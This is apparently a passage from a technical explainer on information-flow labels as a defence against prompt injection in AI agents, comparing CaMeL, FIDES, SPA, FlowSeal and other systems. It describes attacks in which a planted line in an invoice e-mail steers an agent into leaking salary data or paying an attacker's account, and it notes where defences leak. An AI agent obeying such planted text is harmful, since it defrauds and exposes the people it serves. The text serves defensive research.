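R₁ and R₂ are the sets of permitted readers, and t₁ and t₂ are true if the corresponding items are trusted. The sign ⊔ means "combined with". The new text may go only to people in both sets (∩), and it is trusted only if both items are (∧). Combining items can therefore remove readers or trust but never add them. In Denning's sense, a lattice is a collection of labels, ordered by how restrictive they are, in which any two can be combined in this way.

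In the invoice example, if the clerk stands for the whole accounts office, the labels are:

| Item | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice e-mail | Clerk, supplier | No |
| Salary file | Clerk, personnel office | Yes |
| Budget | Clerk | Yes |
| Text based on the e-mail and the salary file | Clerk | No |
| Text based on the e-mail and the budget | Clerk | No |

The software then enforces two rules. The reader rule allows data to go only to its permitted readers. The trust rule prevents untrusted data from determining a consequential action, such as a payment.

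Suppose a planted line gets the agent to draft a reply using the salary file. The supplier may read the e-mail but not the salary file, so only the clerk may read the draft, and the software refuses to send it. The software does this whether or not the text contains a salary, so it would also block a harmless thank-you note if the model had written it with the salary file in its context.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent takes the account number from the e-mail. The company lets the bank read account details to make payments. The payment order passes the reader rule because the number goes only to the bank and to the supplier, who sent it. But the order fails the trust rule because the account number, which determines who gets the money, came from an untrusted e-mail. The agent could still pay into the account listed in the company's own records, if those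 records are trusted.

Costa and colleagues point out that the reader rule alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. It limits what a hijacked agent can disclose, but the agent can still take other harmful actions. With the trust rule alone, confidential data can leave only when trusted input led to the disclosure, so the disclosure was presumably intentional.

The reader rule also blocks the reply the clerk wanted, because the approval depends on the budget, which the supplier may not read. To send the reply, the company has to decide that the supplier may learn only the approval decision. Researchers call this kind of release declassification. Endorsement is their term for deciding to treat untrusted data as trusted. An agent that could do neither would be very safe but would not help much with invoices.

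### Keeping the planner away from the e-mail

An ordinary agent has one context, and that context's label combines the labels of everything the agent has read. Once the agent opens the invoice e-mail, the whole context is untrusted, and so is every tool call the model chooses afterwards. Under the trust rule, the agent cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the task.

Willison's dual-model pattern, which he proposed in April 2023, avoids this. It is the dual LLM design from the earlier table: the privileged model has the tools, and the quarantined model reads the untrusted text. For the invoice, it could work like this:

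1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and asks for the e-mail.
2. Ordinary software fetches the e-mail, stores it and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as EMAIL-1.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the amount in EMAIL-1. The software stores the answer as AMOUNT-1.
4. The privileged model asks for a comparison of AMOUNT-1 with the budget and a reply based on the result. The software fills in the stored values as it carries out these steps.

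A line in the e-mail can still make the quarantined model report the wrong amount, but it cannot add the salary file to the plan, because the planning model never reads the line. This separation doesn't control which values go into the planned steps, however. If the plan includes a payment to the account given in the e-mail, the attacker can supply the account number.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds checks on those values. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, the quarantined model extracts it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against that tool's policy, which might require a payee's account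 number to come from a trusted source.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection covered by its threat model succeeded. These are CaMeL's published results, as given by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

A later test found a much larger loss of usefulness. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, the number fell from 34 to 18. This doesn't contradict the published figure, which covers more kinds of task and a different model. Banking is hard for this kind of defence because users often ask the agent to read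 a bill or a letter and act on it.

CaMeL's separation of the two models is strong, but nobody has proved that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues found that some information can escape it through the program's control flow and retry handling.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model see more of the data that tools return. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label on the planner's context. It hides only the parts that would make the context less trusted or more confidential, and replaces each with a named variable. In an e-mail, for instance, the planner might see a date that the mail system supplied but not the subject or the body.

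Sometimes the planner has to know what a hidden item contains before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The software stores the e-mails in variables.
2. A quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and the software restricts the answer to true or false.
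3. The planner looks at that answer. If it is true, it asks the quarantined model to extract the details into another variable.
4. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, without seeing the details.

The true-or-false answer is still untrusted, but FIDES also records its type. A policy can accept the answer because a single true or false can't contain a planted instruction. The attacker can still invent a meeting and choose its details, so such a policy suits calendar entries better than payments.

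Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. In simplified form:

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the stored data, and =_L means that they look the same to someone who sees only the public parts. The function g is the combined effect of the tool calls the agent made. If only the confidential data differs, the same calls will leave the same public data behind, so they can't have copied a secret into it. But the formula holds g fixed, and the agent's choice of calls can also reveal confidential information. If the agent writes to the supplier only when the budget exceeds €10,000, an e-mail reveals that the budget is above that amount. Costa and colleagues chose not to rule this out because doing so would in effect forbid the agent from taking publicly visible actions after it had read anything confidential.

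They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. After correcting some of AgentDojo's scoring, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with them on. No attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent with policy checks either, so FIDES mainly adds usefulness. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed without attacks.

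| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. FIDES did worse on travel because the policies already allowed most of the tools those tasks needed, and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, it completed 68% of the travel tasks.

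Some of the failures were deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids. In another banking task, the user asked for a password change if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner checked only the amounts and dates, which were trusted, and never opened the descriptions that outsiders had written. Its context stayed trusted, so it could change the password. A single label for the whole list of transactions would have blocked the password change.

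### Checking a whole plan before it runs

FIDES checks each tool call just before it runs, so the agent may have sent an e-mail or changed a record by the time a call is blocked. SPA, the design by Girrens and Wang, checks the complete plan before any tool runs. The planner has to write the plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including tool calls, branches and loops. The software works through the plan, combines the labels at each step and rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break a rule. A step inside a branch also inherits the label of the condition, so the rules that stop an untrusted e-mail from determining who receives a payment also stop it from determining whether the payment happens.

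If SPA rejects a plan, the request fails and the planner gets no second attempt. This is inconvenient, but it means the planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until SPA accepts it.

SPA also keeps labels on data that the agent saves between requests. In the earlier example, the clerk's agent saved a note with the attacker's account number and used it a month later. Under SPA, the later planner would see a description of the note but not its contents. The account number would keep its untrusted label, so SPA would prevent it from determining who gets paid.

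Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Even without the label checks, only 0.4% of attacks succeeded, because the planted text never reached the planner. With the checks, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0% and the checks stopped about 53% of all runs. When the researchers divided the tasks into several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3% with the checks, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. That 0.2% may be a scoring error, because AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plans.

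The researchers acknowledge that their attacks did not strongly test text that has no effect until a later request. They also tried hiding the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, in case an attacker had written one. With the label checks on, task completion without attacks then fell to 6.7%, mainly because the software couldn't match the tool the planner specified to a real one.

### A proof that covers the agent's program

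Garby and colleagues build the labels into a programming language, the LLMbda calculus, rather than relying on one fixed agent design. Every value in the language has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A programmer can implement the dual-model pattern in the language by starting a separate conversation for untrusted text and discarding it afterwards.

The researchers proved that every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, satisfies noninterference, which means that data an observer may not see has no effect on the results that observer can see. Unlike FIDES's explicit secrecy, noninterference covers the agent's choices as well as the data it copies. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program, and proved that the software running the agent matches the mathematics.

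The proof leaves one gap, because secret data may affect whether a program finishes. The researchers also prove a limit on how much this can reveal:

TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of visible results for two inputs that differ only in their hidden parts, and TV is again the distance between them. The program fails to finish with probability d₁ on the first input and d₂ on the second, perhaps because a label check stopped it. If the program always finishes, d₁ and d₂ are zero, and P₁ and P₂ are identical.

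To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori. It first tests its program in a simulated bank, where it can correct mistakes without reading any untrusted data, and then runs the program on the real accounts. With GPT-5.2 and both systems' checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may endorse untrusted data in advance when a task seems to require it. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

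Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so these cases are weak evidence of how well the labels work. The other, harder combinations accounted for 423 runs and both failures. In each failure, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack, but it also could not do that kind of task for an honest user.

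All four attacks that succeeded against SPA without its label checks were also in one banking task, in which the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. If the user lets a document decide the payment, the software can't use labels to tell an attacker's document from a genuine one, so somebody has to check the account number another way.

### Labels inside the database

An agent often gets its data from a database that combines many people's records into one answer. A single label on that answer would not show which rows contributed to it. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose enforcing flow rules inside the database, so that the rules apply to every agent that uses it.

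Their system, FlowGuard, uses a standard way of writing down where a result came from. For example:

a₁ × b₁ + a₁ × b₂

Multiplication means the database joined two rows, and addition means it merged the results, so this output row depends on a₁, b₁ and b₂. An administrator can write a policy about the contributing rows, and FlowGuard rewrites each query so that the database enforces the policy while computing the answer.

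To guard against prompt injection, the database marks everything users or agents write as unchecked until it passes some check. It drops any output row that depends on unchecked data. A similar policy can protect confidential data by dropping statistics based on fewer than three people. Otherwise, a query for the average salary in a one-person department would reveal that person's salary.

In early tests, FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries. But Summers and colleagues have not yet extended it to agents that work in many steps with other tools. The injection policy also depends on the check that clears a row, and if that check is a filter for malicious text, an attacker may get past it.

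### When labels spread

Combining labels can only make them more restrictive, so a long task tends to end with data that almost nobody may read and that the agent may use for almost no decisions. Researchers call this label creep, and it helps explain the losses in CaMeL and SPA. Other systems have lost about as much. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies and completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without the policies and 8 with them.

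In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce the spread of sensitive labels. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls without a language model and measured the share of calls that involved a sensitive label. This share only approximates lost usefulness, because a real policy might allow some of those calls.

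Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central orchestrator raised the share by about 5 percentage points. Dividing a task among more agents also reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. Restricting the sensitive tools to a few agents helped too, which supports using a separate agent for the payroll.

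No arrangement stopped the spread completely, because some tasks have to combine sensitive data with other data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a practical system also needs a way to release information.

More precise labels might also help. FIDES assumes that everything in a model's context may have influenced its answer. Costa and colleagues describe an alternative in which software finds the messages that influenced the answer, has the model answer again using only those messages, and labels the new answer based on their labels.

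### Releasing information on purpose

A company can limit a release by allowing only a few fixed answers, as L3M does when an agent reads a web page. Telling the supplier only whether the invoice is within budget reveals at most one bit. But ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish among 1,024 possible budgets, so a supplier who sends invoices for different amounts could gradually work out the figure. The company therefore also has to limit the number of answers.

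A reply in ordinary prose can't be restricted in this way, so a model may have to judge whether it is safe to send. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which uses a model for this to protect personal data from people who ask an agent for it. FlowSeal checks every message or document the agent tries to share. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the records with the proposed text and answers only "safe" or "blocked". Sharing a summary of two people's records requires permission for both.

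The researchers designed three new attacks that use ordinary requests to get an agent to disclose data. In one, a defence that relied on the agent's own judgement leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items, while FlowSeal leaked 0.5%. Across all the tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, it reduced leaks from 34.7% to zero.

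The agent can't skip FlowSeal's check, and the person asking for data doesn't interact with the model that runs the check. But the researchers' proof of confidentiality assumes that this model never wrongly returns "safe". They also excluded prompt injection from their threat model, so the leak rates don't show how well FlowSeal would work with a hijacked agent.

### Wrong labels

Software that enforces a policy perfectly can still leak data if a label is wrong. Costa and colleagues label an e-mail's permitted readers using its sender and recipient addresses, which is too strict if people have shared the e-mail more widely. Labels can also be too generous, for instance if a company trusts all mail from a supplier whose mailbox an attacker has taken over.

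Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A programmer who forgets to label a new tool's output could therefore create a vulnerability without noticing. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer but would make more tasks fail.

Most of these systems also trust whatever the user types. In Anthropic's internal exercise, an employee pasted an attacker's prompt into Claude Code. Such a system would have labeled that prompt as trusted because it came from the employee. Software could label pasted text separately, but people often paste text because they want the agent to follow it.

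### Influence that leaves no words behind

When a model summarises a document, translates it or uses it only to choose the next step, the document may determine what the agent does even if none of its words appear in the tool call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing program that looks for this kind of influence in an agent's logs.

NeuroTaint first reconstructs where the agent got its information, including notes from earlier sessions. It then looks for text in the tool call that resembles a source in wording or meaning. If it finds none, it checks whether the agent would still have made the call if the suspicious source had contained something neutral. In the invoice example, it would check whether the agent would have opened the salary file without the planted line.

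The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, covering 20 agent frameworks. About 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found about 94% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a tracker modelled on FIDES. The scenarios included the kinds of influence it was designed to find, so the gap might be smaller on other data.

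NeuroTaint also works only after the agent has finished. It could help a company discover why a payment went to the wrong account, but it wouldn't have stopped it. FIDES assumes that a model's answer depends on everything in its context, which removes the need to determine what influenced the answer. This is safer but blocks more harmless work.

Neither approach protects the clerk from a false summary. The clerk may read the e-mail, so the reader rule also lets the clerk read a summary of it, and showing text usually doesn't count as a consequential action. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's stated aims exclude this kind of harm. The software could mark the summary as untrusted, but a clerk who saw that warning on every summary might soon stop noticing it.

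### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which tools are consequential, who may receive each kind of data and when to make an exception. A mistake in these decisions can block legitimate work or let an attack through. In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy. Girrens and Wang point out that this allows detailed rules, such as requiring an account number to come from a particular source, but makes security depend on many policies being correct and complete. SPA applies one general rule to every tool, though the company still has to set the labels each tool accepts.

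An accounts office might manage this for a mail tool, a file store and a bank, but it would be harder for a general assistant that connects to hundreds of services, each of which can add features. CaMeL can ask the user to approve an action that its policy would otherwise block, but if it asked often, users would approve requests carelessly, as they did in Anthropic's study.

Progent reduces this work by having a model write its policies. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested it on part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They ran the whole test three times and used both a standard attack and one adapted to Progent.

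| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers did not test CaMeL or FIDES, and they call the result preliminary. The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, so the test is weak evidence of how well Progent would resist a more skilful attacker.
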